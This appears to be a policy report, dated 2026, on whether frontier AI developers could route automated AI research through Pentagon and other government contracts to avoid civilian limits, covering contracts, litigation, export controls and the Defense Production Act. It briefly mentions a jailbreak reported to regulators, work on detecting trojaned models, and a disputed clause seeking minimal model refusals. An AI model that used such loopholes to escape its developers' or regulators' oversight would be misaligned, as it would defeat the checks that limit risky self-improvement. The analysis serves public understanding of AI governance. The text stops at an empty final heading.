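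### Classified networks in 2026

In early March 2026, Claude was still the only frontier model in use on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to SpaceWar (2026). Much of that use ran through Palantir. *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon separately used Anthropic's technology under the $200 million pilot program to analyze imagery and other intelligence. The other three companies in the program had not yet reached classified systems.

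OpenAI had already agreed to join them there. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) reported the agreement on February 28, the day after OpenAI signed it and just after the Pentagon's relationship with Anthropic had broken down over terms of use. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes some of the wording. OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as drones. It runs its own safety filters alongside the models and can update the filters. OpenAI staff with security clearances, including safety researchers, work with the government on the system.

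Under the contract amendment of the same date, OpenAI engineers will also help government employees install and use the system, and can go to "warfighting support settings" such as combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told The Intercept that the documents show company engineers working much more closely with the military than outsiders had understood. The tasks described for these engineers concern a system that OpenAI has already built. The engineers could report problems that the company fixes in a later model, but engineers visiting a large commercial customer do the same.

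The Pentagon may use OpenAI's system for "all lawful purposes", subject to limits on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and certain high-stakes decisions. None of those limits concerns AI research, so a military laboratory could argue that it may use the model to write code and design experiments for a new model of its own. OpenAI's ordinary commercial terms forbid customers from using its models' output to build competing models, but the published parts of the defense agreement do not include such a rule. If Congress banned this research without exempting the military, "all lawful purposes" would no longer cover it. The phrase also does not authorize or fund OpenAI's research on its own successor models.

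The agreement does not cover the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency. OpenAI says serving them would require a new agreement.

On May 1 the Pentagon announced a larger group of suppliers for classified networks. *After Rift With Anthropic, DOD Signs With 7 New AI Firms* lists OpenAI, Google, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Reflection AI. By then xAI had merged with SpaceX, so the Grok models now belong to a company that was already a major defense contractor. The Pentagon has published few of the agreements' terms.

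Reflection AI, which former Google DeepMind researchers founded in 2024, had not announced a commercial product when the Pentagon chose it, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The other companies on this list could start by supplying models or services they already sold. Reflection had only said that it planned to release a large language model, so its agreement must at least involve a model that was not yet on sale. The Pentagon may simply have arranged access in advance. It is unknown whether it is also helping to pay for the model's development.

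#### The removal of Anthropic

At the end of February, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label usually meant for companies linked to foreign adversaries. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products within about six months. The military needed longer, and in September about a tenth of its classified work still had to be moved off them. All the work on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helps analysts find targets, had moved months earlier, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Its users had newer versions of ChatGPT and Grok instead.

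The Pentagon confirmed in early October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. 吳 (2026), in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*, cites BBC reporting that the military had relied on Claude until that month, including in operations against Iran. Claude helped sort satellite and drone images, identify possible targets, conduct research, and gather intelligence. A former defense official told the BBC that removing it would be painful because such systems are not "plug and play".

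These accounts are indirect evidence of what Anthropic had been doing. Officials talked about moving analysts and software from one finished model to another, and did not mention a training program or research project that another developer had to take over. They might not tell reporters about a secret project, but Anthropic's best-known military work was the use of existing models.

Courts have issued conflicting rulings on the designation, which rests on two laws. In late August a federal district judge ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally. A month later the federal appeals court in Washington upheld Anthropic's exclusion from military contracts (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On October 21, a bipartisan group of 17 former officials filed a brief urging the court to reconsider and warning that its ruling threatened all defense contractors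 (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, 2026). The brief is the latest known step in the case. As far as published reports show, the Pentagon began December 2026 without Anthropic and with OpenAI, Google and xAI as its main suppliers of frontier models.

### How close the known terms come to research

A contract can pay for using an existing model, adapting it for military work, or doing research toward a new one. The published terms almost all cover use and adaptation, but adaptation can overlap with research.

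#### Use of existing models

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI portal, is the largest public example of use. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and was meant for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Nearly 1.7 million people had used it by July, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). The department added ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August. *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the expansion as part of a push to bring AI further into everyday military work.

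The Pentagon's enterprise generative AI portal can handle sensitive information but not classified information. OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil supports paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Its uses include filling out travel forms, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

GenAI.mil would be poorly suited to automating AI research, which requires a model to start experiments, read the results and start new ones without waiting for a person. One official complained to Vincent in September that other software could not connect to the portal and that users could not build agents. The department had been teaching sailors to build agents in July, so access may vary between users. The official also said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription.

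The military also gets access to commercial models outside the portal and the 2025 agreements. When CDAO announced the awards, it mentioned several other routes, including an Army system that uses software from the company Ask Sage, and a data platform called Advana. A count of the developers' own contracts would therefore understate how much the military uses their models. The undercount matters little for automated research, because an agency that buys access through an intermediary has no say in how the developer trains its next model.

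#### Adaptation for military work

Adaptation changes the model itself, usually through fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Anthropic said that its 2025 agreement would produce prototypes fine-tuned on Pentagon data. A company might, for example, use thousands of old intelligence reports to teach a model how analysts write and what their abbreviations mean. The fine-tuned model performs better at the task it was trained for but keeps most of the original's abilities and weaknesses.

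California's SB 53 counts both the computing used to train the original model and the computing used for fine-tuning toward its threshold for a frontier model. A military version of a frontier model is therefore also a frontier model under the law, even if the developer made only minor adjustments for the Pentagon.

OpenAI's contract contains the most advanced form of adaptation in the released documents. According to The Intercept, one version lists a task called "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models", aimed at "national security problem sets". That version also has the disputed clause on refusals, which OpenAI and the Pentagon say is not in the final contract. The same task heading appears in the February 27 amendment, which covers classified networks, but everything beneath it is redacted.

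The words "testing, evaluation, and refinement" do not specify how OpenAI would refine the models. If its engineers chose the training examples and ran the tests, the work would be ordinary adaptation. If they instead gave a model a set of military problems and told it to write new training examples, retrain copies of itself, score them and keep the best, the work would be automated AI research, even if it produced only a military version of an existing model. The phrase "iterative refinement," which appears in all four 2025 agreements, could also describe either process.

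A civilian limit might treat the two cases differently. Amodei's proposed wait would apply before a new model helps build the next one, but it is unclear whether a fine-tuned military version would count as the next model. If it did not, a developer could use adaptation contracts to practice many automated research techniques during the wait. The developer would gain less than from a full research program, because fine-tuning does not fully show how a change would work in a large training run.

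#### Research toward new models

A contract for research on a successor model would probably need terms that the published agreements lack. It would list a model that did not yet exist as a deliverable, provide for the computing power to train that model or require the company to supply it, and settle who owned the training methods. The Pentagon's initial commitments of about $2 million each could not have paid for training a frontier model.

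In October 2025, US Cyber Command gave OpenAI a one-year agreement worth $3.5 million for "AI platform training", according to HigherGov. This almost certainly meant teaching Cyber Command's staff, not training a model, because the government's product code for the award, U012, is for teaching people to use information technology. The award is still larger than all the money that the database showed in March 2026 for OpenAI's $200 million agreement.

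The redactions leave more doubt about the later agreements than about the original ones. Of the redacted deliverables, only the Mission Models task has a heading that suggests work on the models themselves. The released Google and xAI documents have no section like the redacted oversight section in OpenAI's contract, but they do not include those companies' contracts for classified networks.

Even less is public about agreements with intelligence agencies. Goldstein relays reports that Anthropic engineers worked with the National Security Agency on offensive cyber operations, but no agreement covering such work has been published. OpenAI would need a separate agreement to serve that agency and has not announced one.

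The blacked-out passages could describe ordinary products, since companies and agencies routinely withhold prices, technical specifications and the names of military users. The redactions prevent outsiders from ruling out restricted research, but they are not evidence of it. The unredacted evidence mainly suggests that the agreements do not cover such research, because the Pentagon's descriptions, the product codes and the tasks the companies name all concern using existing technology.

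### Government programs for automated AI research

An agency could also sponsor automated AI research through its own program. The most likely sponsors would be the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research; IARPA, its counterpart for the intelligence agencies; and the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories. None of the developers' published agreements or award records points to a DARPA or IARPA program that pays for AI systems to do frontier AI research, though both agencies have funded work on related problems.

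DARPA's Data-Driven Discovery of Models program, announced in 2016, came closest in purpose to automating AI research. It aimed to let experts without data science training build statistical models automatically. A crop disease specialist, for example, would supply the data and the question, and the software would choose a method, fit the model and test it. This automated part of a data scientist's job, but on problems far smaller than designing a frontier model. DARPA later ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that ended in 2025, in which teams built systems to find and repair software flaws. IARPA's TrojAI program looked for ways to detect hidden malicious behavior in trained models. Better tools for writing and checking code could help automate AI research, but neither program had that goal.

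Congress has given the Energy Department money for work closer to automated AI research. Section 50404 of the 2025 budget law known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act provided $150 million, available through September 2026, to prepare the national laboratories' scientific data for use in AI and to begin "seed efforts for self-improving artificial intelligence models for science and engineering". Congress did not define "self-improving", so a model that became better at predicting the properties of new materials as experiments produced more data could qualify without ever designing another model.

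The terms of this program also make it unlikely to conceal restricted research. Congress directed the department to provide the resulting models to the scientific community through a shared computing system, and did not make the work a classified project. The funding also had to cover preparing data across all the laboratories. A developer that wanted to keep its successor models and methods to itself would gain little from joining. Still, Congress has been willing to name self-improving AI in the law and pay for it, at least for science.

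The Energy Department's larger effort is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump established by executive order in November 2025. It aims to combine the laboratories' data and supercomputers in one platform, train scientific models, and create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The order names fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy, quantum science and semiconductors, but not AI research. However, a platform on which agents run scientific experiments would contain many of the tools needed to experiment on AI models.

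AI developers already supply models to the laboratories that design and maintain US nuclear weapons. OpenAI has deployed models at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia to speed up scientific research and support national security. In July 2025 Lawrence Livermore announced that it would make Claude available to more than 10,000 scientists and other staff for work in areas such as nuclear deterrence, energy security and materials science. Some of those scientists study AI and could use the models to help design and test new AI models. No announced laboratory agreement pays a developer for this use, but a laboratory could start such a project within its existing research budget, without a separate contract for it.

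## Who decides what research is done under a defense contract

Either the developer or the government could propose adding automated AI research to a defense agreement. A developer might want to continue work that a civilian limit had stopped, in which case it would need a willing official. Or the government might want the work and press a reluctant developer to do it, and the outcome would depend on what officials can do to a company that refuses. The best evidence of that so far is what happened after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, although that dispute was about the use of finished models.

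### Whether a developer would seek the work

A developer could easily propose automated AI research under a defense contract. Agencies can consider unsolicited proposals, and under the 2025 agreements the companies already brief Pentagon officials on their future models. But a developer might not want to propose it, because the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly asked for limits on frontier development.

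Amodei argued in his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. He called for outside evaluators inside every frontier company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and as much coordination with authoritarian governments as possible.

#### Anthropic's own measures

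Anthropic acted alone at the end of November, delaying pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). The company is also moving more than 100 staff to safety work (Constantin, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026).

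The 14-day wait is the step that comes closest to limiting automated research. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes this promise, whose wording makes no exception for government-funded research. Parekh adds that safety and security work may still use the new model. "Security" presumably means protecting Anthropic's models and systems, but a company that wanted to help a military customer could try to interpret it to include national security.

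Anthropic would hardly need a Pentagon contract to avoid its two-week wait. Amodei describes the measures as experiments, so the company could end the wait without breaking a permanent commitment. Negotiating a research contract would also take far longer than two weeks, and Anthropic could not currently use a Pentagon contract this way because the Pentagon has excluded it from its contracts. Häggström considers the wait almost worthless as a safety measure. Even if runaway self-improvement took six more generations of Claude, an assumption he considers optimistic, the waits would add 84 days in total.

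#### The proposed laws and shared limits

A binding law would give developers more reason to look for an exemption. Besides the 60-to-90-day wait, Amodei's November proposal includes a risk assessment each time a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally. Government testers or licensed outsiders could block training as well as release. Other rules would hold back models whose safety had not kept up with their abilities.

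Parekh's summary of these principles lists no exemption for government work. They would apply to companies at or near the frontier, including those that take on military customers. But Amodei also writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and legislators who agreed could use that argument to exempt the armed forces and their suppliers.

In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed in most areas. This would do little to limit contract work, since a state probably could not enforce a stricter ban on research that a federal agency had ordered.

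The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan would be harder to avoid than a regulator who reads reports. They would have the same kind of access as employees, so they could notice if a company moved its best researchers and a large amount of computing power to a project they could not enter. But they could not examine a classified project unless the law required evaluators with security clearances and the agency let them in.

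Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal on the same day as Amodei's. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). They also write, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, that national security gives countries a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. Both ideas can be right, but they conflict if a government asks for a model above the agreed limit.

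The OpenAI proposal would limit what a model can do, regardless of how it was produced, so in principle it would cover military models as well as commercial ones. The suggested measure of ability is perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. A developer could run that test on a classified model, but the Pentagon might classify the score, and then rival developers could not tell whether the developer had kept to the agreement.

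#### The competitive motive

A developer would gain most from a defense contract if it were the only one exempted from a strict limit. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and therefore considers a six-week delay very substantial. A company that could keep working while its rivals waited 90 days might take the lead or greatly extend it.

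If one developer obtained a research contract, the others would notice, or at least suspect, and ask for the same treatment. When OpenAI made its classified agreement, it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. If several developers obtained research contracts, none would gain much over the others, and the civilian limit would restrain only companies without a military customer. A developer that expected this might prefer a law with no exemption, but a developer might also apply for a contract as a precaution if it expected a rival to get one first.

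### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited them from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what happened next, based on the appeals court's opinion.

In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to put language allowing "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on February 24 and demanded that Anthropic accept such a term by February 27. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk, and Anthropic received the notice by email the next day. On March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products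 as soon as practical and within 180 days.

#### The two sides' reasons

The Pentagon argues that the law and elected officials, not a supplier's terms of service, should determine what the military may do. Some critics of military AI share part of this concern. Khlaaf, who objects to the Pentagon's agreements on safety grounds, told The Intercept that private companies now have the power to make decisions in warfare that are ultimately the state's responsibility.

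The Pentagon also worried that Anthropic might design Claude not to help with a lawful operation the company disapproved of. Anthropic could do this because it trains Claude, decides what the model refuses, and issues new versions.

Anthropic was concerned that the military would use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. A contract that allowed all lawful uses would prevent these only where the law already did. Congress has passed few laws specific to AI, and the executive branch can change its own policies. Anthropic wanted the contract itself to prohibit both uses, so that later officials could not remove the prohibitions without Anthropic's consent.

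#### The courts

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the designation rests on two laws. In August, a federal judge in California found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" for Anthropic's criticism of the Pentagon's position on AI, as Kelley reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026).

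The other case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which allows agencies to exclude risky products from their systems. On September 25, the appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under that law by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design to prevent it from performing national-security functions", according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

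The restrictions also apply to other defense contractors when they work for the Pentagon, as Press Rundown notes in *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). An aircraft manufacturer, for example, could not use Claude to write software for a military order. Anthropic therefore stood to lose business from these contractors as well as its own agreement.

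On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even with no evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, also objected to the ruling (Jones, *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute*, 2026).

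Anthropic has a reasonable chance of another hearing. The same court has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive branch since 2018. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) concluded in late November that the full court would probably take up this one. For now, the September ruling keeps Claude out of Pentagon work.

#### What the dispute implies for research

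Neither of Anthropic's conditions concerned automated AI research. The Pentagon is not known to have asked the company to have Claude train a successor, and Anthropic is not known to have refused to do so. The dispute therefore doesn't show how either side would respond to such a proposal. A developer's position on autonomous weapons, or on permitting every lawful use, doesn't necessarily determine whether it would accept a research contract.

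It does show how much pressure the Pentagon will apply to a supplier whose conditions it considers unacceptable. A developer deciding whether to turn down a research request would have to take that into account.

Excluding a company is a poor way to obtain research, however, because it ends the company's work for the Pentagon while the company's own research continues. Anthropic kept training models throughout the dispute and later chose to delay one. If the Pentagon wanted a particular developer's researchers and methods, excluding that developer would cut off access to them. The threat of exclusion might still work on a company that had not yet refused, especially one that depended heavily on government customers.

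The appeals court's reasoning also applies poorly to a refusal to do research. The judges accepted that Anthropic might alter a model the military already relied on. A company that declined to start a new project would not create that danger, because the project would not yet be part of any military system. The Pentagon would need a different reason, or a broader reading of the ruling like the one Anthropic warns about.

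The same reasoning could encourage the Pentagon to seek more influence over how developers train their models. If it sees a developer's control over design as a security risk, it can exclude the developer or ask to supervise the next model's training. Supervision would bring it closer to research on successor models, even if officials only wanted to make sure the model followed orders.

### The terms OpenAI and Google accepted

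OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes" but says it obtained protections in other ways. It keeps "full discretion" over its safety filters and other controls, and it does not give the Pentagon models that lack safety training. The contract also refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they stood when the parties signed, so the company believes later policy changes would not widen the permitted uses. OpenAI could end the agreement if the government broke its terms.

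OpenAI argues that these protections are easier to enforce than a written ban because its own staff can see whether its systems are working as agreed. The company keeps control of the technology, while Anthropic wanted a promise about how the customer would behave. But the contract's limit on autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, so it does not forbid a use that the 2023 policy already permits.

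Control over safety training may matter more for research than the limits on use. A military laboratory that wanted to experiment with a less restricted version of an OpenAI model would need the company to supply one, and OpenAI says this agreement does not provide for that. OpenAI can also decide how to change its safeguards, but that discretion does not determine which new research tasks the two parties might add.

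Google reportedly gave up more by agreeing to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Axios cites a report by The Information for this in *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, criticized the deal because Google "can't veto usage" and, in Turner's view, relied on hopeful wording without legal force. A Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

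"Safety settings" could mean only filters outside the model, which engineers can loosen in minutes, or also the model's own tendency to refuse, which usually takes further training to change. If Google must retrain a model on request, the Pentagon already has some say over the company's development work. But a request to loosen a safeguard in an existing model is very different from an order to have that model design the next one.

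#### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

The clearest known attempt to influence how a developer trains a model is the disputed clause on refusals in OpenAI's contract documents. In the version The Intercept obtained, labeled P00003, OpenAI was to refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security uses with "minimal refusal rates".

The Intercept has some evidence that the two sides agreed to the clause. A separate document that both parties signed on February 6 indicates that OpenAI accepted the contents of an expanded P00003 that day. None of the documents the outlet received is labeled a draft, and the Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that this one was final but then withdrew that confirmation.

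OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the wording, the company rejected it, and the Pentagon agreed to remove it before the parties signed. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI, which is narrower than saying the company never agreed to it. The public cannot check either account without the final version.

According to both accounts, the Pentagon wanted the clause. It asked for a model that the developer would train to behave differently, not just permission to use an ordinary one. Anthropic had already built models that refuse less often when handling classified material, so this kind of request was not unusual, although the word "minimal" suggests a much larger change.

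If OpenAI's account is correct, the company also refused a Pentagon demand in February and still signed an agreement for classified networks three weeks later. The Pentagon may have cared less about this clause than about "all lawful purposes", or it may have been more flexible because it was about to lose Anthropic. In either case, a developer that the Pentagon needs can sometimes refuse work it does not want. Developers would have less bargaining power if more suppliers could do the same work.

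### Export controls and approval of releases

The government can also pressure a developer by controlling whether it may sell its models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, soon after their release. According to Techdirt's Masnick, the cause was a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, which Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had reported to the government. The order required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, but Anthropic shut the models down for everyone. They were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

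Export rules can affect a company's internal research as well as its sales. Under US law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. Frontier developers employ many foreign researchers, and a company that had to bar them from its newest model could not easily use that model to help build the next one. Officials could therefore use export rules to slow automated research, even without a law that mentions it.

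Anthropic made commitments to the government before it restored the models on July 1, reportedly including computing power for joint research. This may be the closest known case of officials obtaining research resources from a developer that needed something from them. "Joint research" could easily mean testing models for dangerous abilities or finding better safeguards, which most supporters of civilian limits would welcome. Nothing known about the arrangement indicates that it involved automating AI research or training a successor. But the episode shows that an agency can restrict a product and then negotiate over what the company will provide in return, without starting from a defense contract.

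Officials had similar leverage over OpenAI that month. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that they asked the company to release GPT-5.6 in stages and approved access customer by customer. The administration has since built a review process for new models but has not published its framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the process a licensing system in practice and notes that outsiders do not know which models it covers. While the criteria are secret, a company that refuses a government request has to consider that the refusal might affect its next approval.

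In both June cases the government used this power to slow the release of models. A government that wanted restricted research would instead be trying to speed up development, and it could offer faster approval to a company that accepted a contract. Such a bargain would be hard to detect because different offices could issue the approval and the contract, and neither document would need to mention the other. No public evidence shows that officials have made such an offer.

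A delayed release could even speed up research inside the company, which may have more computing power available for experiments while customers wait.

### The Defense Production Act

During the February dispute, Pentagon officials also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic drop its safeguards. Amodei replied that the two threats were contradictory, because one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential. The Pentagon excluded the company instead, so no court had to decide how far the act extends.

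#### What the act can compel

Section 101 of the Defense Production Act lets the president require any company capable of performing a defense contract to accept it and put it ahead of other work. The Commerce Department's rules call these "rated orders". A company that willfully refuses one can be fined up to $10,000, and a responsible person can be imprisoned for up to a year. Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them.

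The act works best for goods and services that a company already sells. If the Pentagon needed more access to a commercial model during a war and the developer had no spare capacity, a rated order could move the Pentagon ahead of the developer's business customers. A similar order to a cloud company could obtain computing power for a military research project, even if the developer that had planned to use it objected.

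The government could also put a priority rating on an existing agreement. If OpenAI's contract required it to refine a model for intelligence analysts, the rating could make the company do that work first. The rating would not add new work, so it would not require OpenAI to train a frontier successor to that model.

#### What it probably cannot compel

Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may reject a rated order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. Frontier developers sell access to models and sometimes adapt them for customers. They have models design and train their successors for their own use, and do not normally sell this as a service. A developer ordered to do this work for the Pentagon could argue that the order falls outside its business.

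The government would answer that Congress wrote section 101 to cover anyone the president finds capable of the work, and that a company automating its own research is plainly capable. The exception for unfamiliar services comes from a regulation, which the administration could amend. The government could also describe the research as an extension of the custom training that developers already provide. That argument would be stronger against a company that had accepted a task like refining mission models than against one that had only sold access to a chatbot.

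Congress excluded employment contracts from the president's priority power, so even a valid order could not make researchers stay at a company. Many of them signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, and some might resign rather than help build a system they considered unsafe. Those who stayed could do only the minimum the contract required. An official can check whether a factory has delivered the right number of engines, but would struggle to prove that a researcher had held back a promising idea.

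#### Orders that conflict with a civilian limit

Section 707 protects a company from damages and penalties for acts that result from complying with an order under the act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), a case about manufacturers of Agent Orange, the Supreme Court described this section as a defense against liability, not a promise that the government would pay a company's losses.

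Suppose a state penalized a developer for continuing research that the developer's own published safety framework prohibited. If the president had ordered the research under the act, the developer could rely on section 707 as well as any exception in the state law. Its defense would be much weaker if the penalty were for a missed report, because an order to do the research would not normally prevent the developer from telling the state about it. Section 707 would not protect research done under an ordinary contract that the developer had sought for itself.

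A new federal ban would be a greater obstacle. If Congress banned automated AI research without exempting the military, a court would probably apply the ban over the 1950 act because the ban would be newer and more specific. The developer might still escape punishment for obeying an order it reasonably believed was valid, so Congress would be wise to state how the two laws interact.

#### Uses of the act that would support a limit

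The government's one major use of the Defense Production Act on frontier developers so far has been to gather information. In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the act to make companies report training runs above 10^26 operations and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A later president could use the same authority to require reports on automated research, including research a company does for an agency.

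The act could help companies slow down together. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination between developers are legally difficult and would need government support. Competitors that agree to delay their products risk violating antitrust law. Section 708 lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defense, and gives participants a legal defense against antitrust claims. A president could try to use it to set up a common waiting period before companies use new models to help build their successors. The attorney general would first have to find that the companies could not reasonably achieve the same purpose with less harm to competition.

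## Whether frontier research could be moved into contract work at scale

Even if a developer and the Pentagon both wanted the research done under contract, it would still need money, computers and people. Today's contracts would pay for a tiny part of the cost, and classified computing and researchers with clearances are scarce. An unclassified contract avoids most of these problems.

### What the contracts could pay for

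In February 2026 Anthropic said its revenue was running at $14 billion a year. A $200 million contract ceiling equals 1.4% of that, or about five days of revenue. The $2 million the Pentagon initially committed equals about 75 minutes of revenue. Anthropic's revenue has grown quickly since February, so both shares are now smaller.

Developers seldom publish what a training run costs. In a 2024 interview, Amodei said the models then in training cost about $1 billion each, and he expected costs of $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. If his forecast was right, the whole ceiling would pay for 2% to 4% of one current run.

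The final training run is only part of the cost, because researchers first run many smaller experiments to find out what works. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, most of it on work other than the final training of released models. $200 million would have covered about two weeks of that spending.

Spending has risen steeply since then. *Google DeepMind After the Merger* (2026) puts Alphabet's planned capital spending for 2026 at $175 billion to $185 billion, nearly double the 2025 figure and mostly for AI computing. Google's Pentagon agreement has a ceiling equal to about ten hours of that spending.

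Individual AI researchers now spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents, according to Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, an article on OpenAI's measurements of its own research. At that rate, the Pentagon's opening $2 million would pay for one researcher's agents for 87 days, and the full $200 million would cover about 24 researchers for a year.

The government could afford much more. The aircraft carrier USS Gerald R. Ford cost about $13 billion, which is more than Amodei's highest figure for a training run. Congress gave civilian and military intelligence programs about $106 billion for 2024 and did not publish a breakdown, so a research program costing several billion dollars could fit within that budget without being publicly disclosed. The committees that approve the budget would still have to agree to the program.

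A developer could also pay most of the cost itself. For research agreements under section 4021, Congress told the defense secretary to limit the government's share to half where practicable. But if a law exempted only government-funded research, the civilian limit would still apply to nearly all of a developer's work.

### Classified computing

The government must approve a data center building before anyone can do classified work in it. Inspectors check the walls, locks and alarms and, at some sites, whether the equipment gives off signals that a spy could read. Officials then authorize each computer system separately. Secret and top secret networks do not connect to the public internet, and data moves between networks only through controlled gateways. A developer would have to bring in its model weights, training data and software and check them for malicious code. Anything its researchers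 produced inside would need review before leaving.

These rules are easier to follow when deploying a finished model than when doing research. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) explains that Claude reached classified networks through secure systems that Palantir and Amazon already ran. Answering analysts' questions can take a modest number of chips, but training a frontier successor can take tens of thousands for months, all of them inside approved space.

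The government does not publish how much classified computing it has, but El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory used for classified work on nuclear weapons, gives a sense of scale. It has 44,544 processors, each of which can perform almost 10^15 operations per second at a precision common in AI training. A training run using 40% of that capacity, a realistic rate, would reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, in about 66 days. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about five times as much computing for Grok 4, a model from July 2025. Matching that would take El Capitan about 11 months, and the laboratory would have to suspend the weapons simulations the government bought it to run.

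In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on more AI data centers for US agencies, with construction starting in 2026. The project would add almost 1.3 gigawatts, about the capacity of OpenAI's very large site in Abilene, Texas. But many agencies would share that capacity across Amazon's unclassified, secret and top secret government clouds, so one training program might get only a fraction of it.

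A data center built on federal land would still need government approval for classified research, though one inside a military base's fence would be easier to guard. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. That October the Air Force offered companies about 3,100 acres on five bases. Private companies would build and run these centers, which could serve ordinary commercial customers.

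New construction would take far too long to matter during a wait of 60 to 90 days, but it might matter under a ban that lasted several years.

### Unclassified contracts

A developer with an unclassified contract could run the research in the data centers it already uses. If the Pentagon supplied sensitive military data, the company would have to secure the systems that held it. Export rules might also bar some foreign employees from accessing the data, but the rest of the company could work as before.

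Such a contract could still forbid disclosure and so remove some of the company's reporting duties in California. The practical objection is therefore weak against the kind of contract that would most reduce the company's duties under today's disclosure laws.

A developer could also split the work with an agency, testing training methods in its own data centers and moving only the military data and the last stage of training to a classified site. The classified part might then fit on a much smaller system, but many people outside the classified work would know how the company had built the model.

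### How many people the work needs

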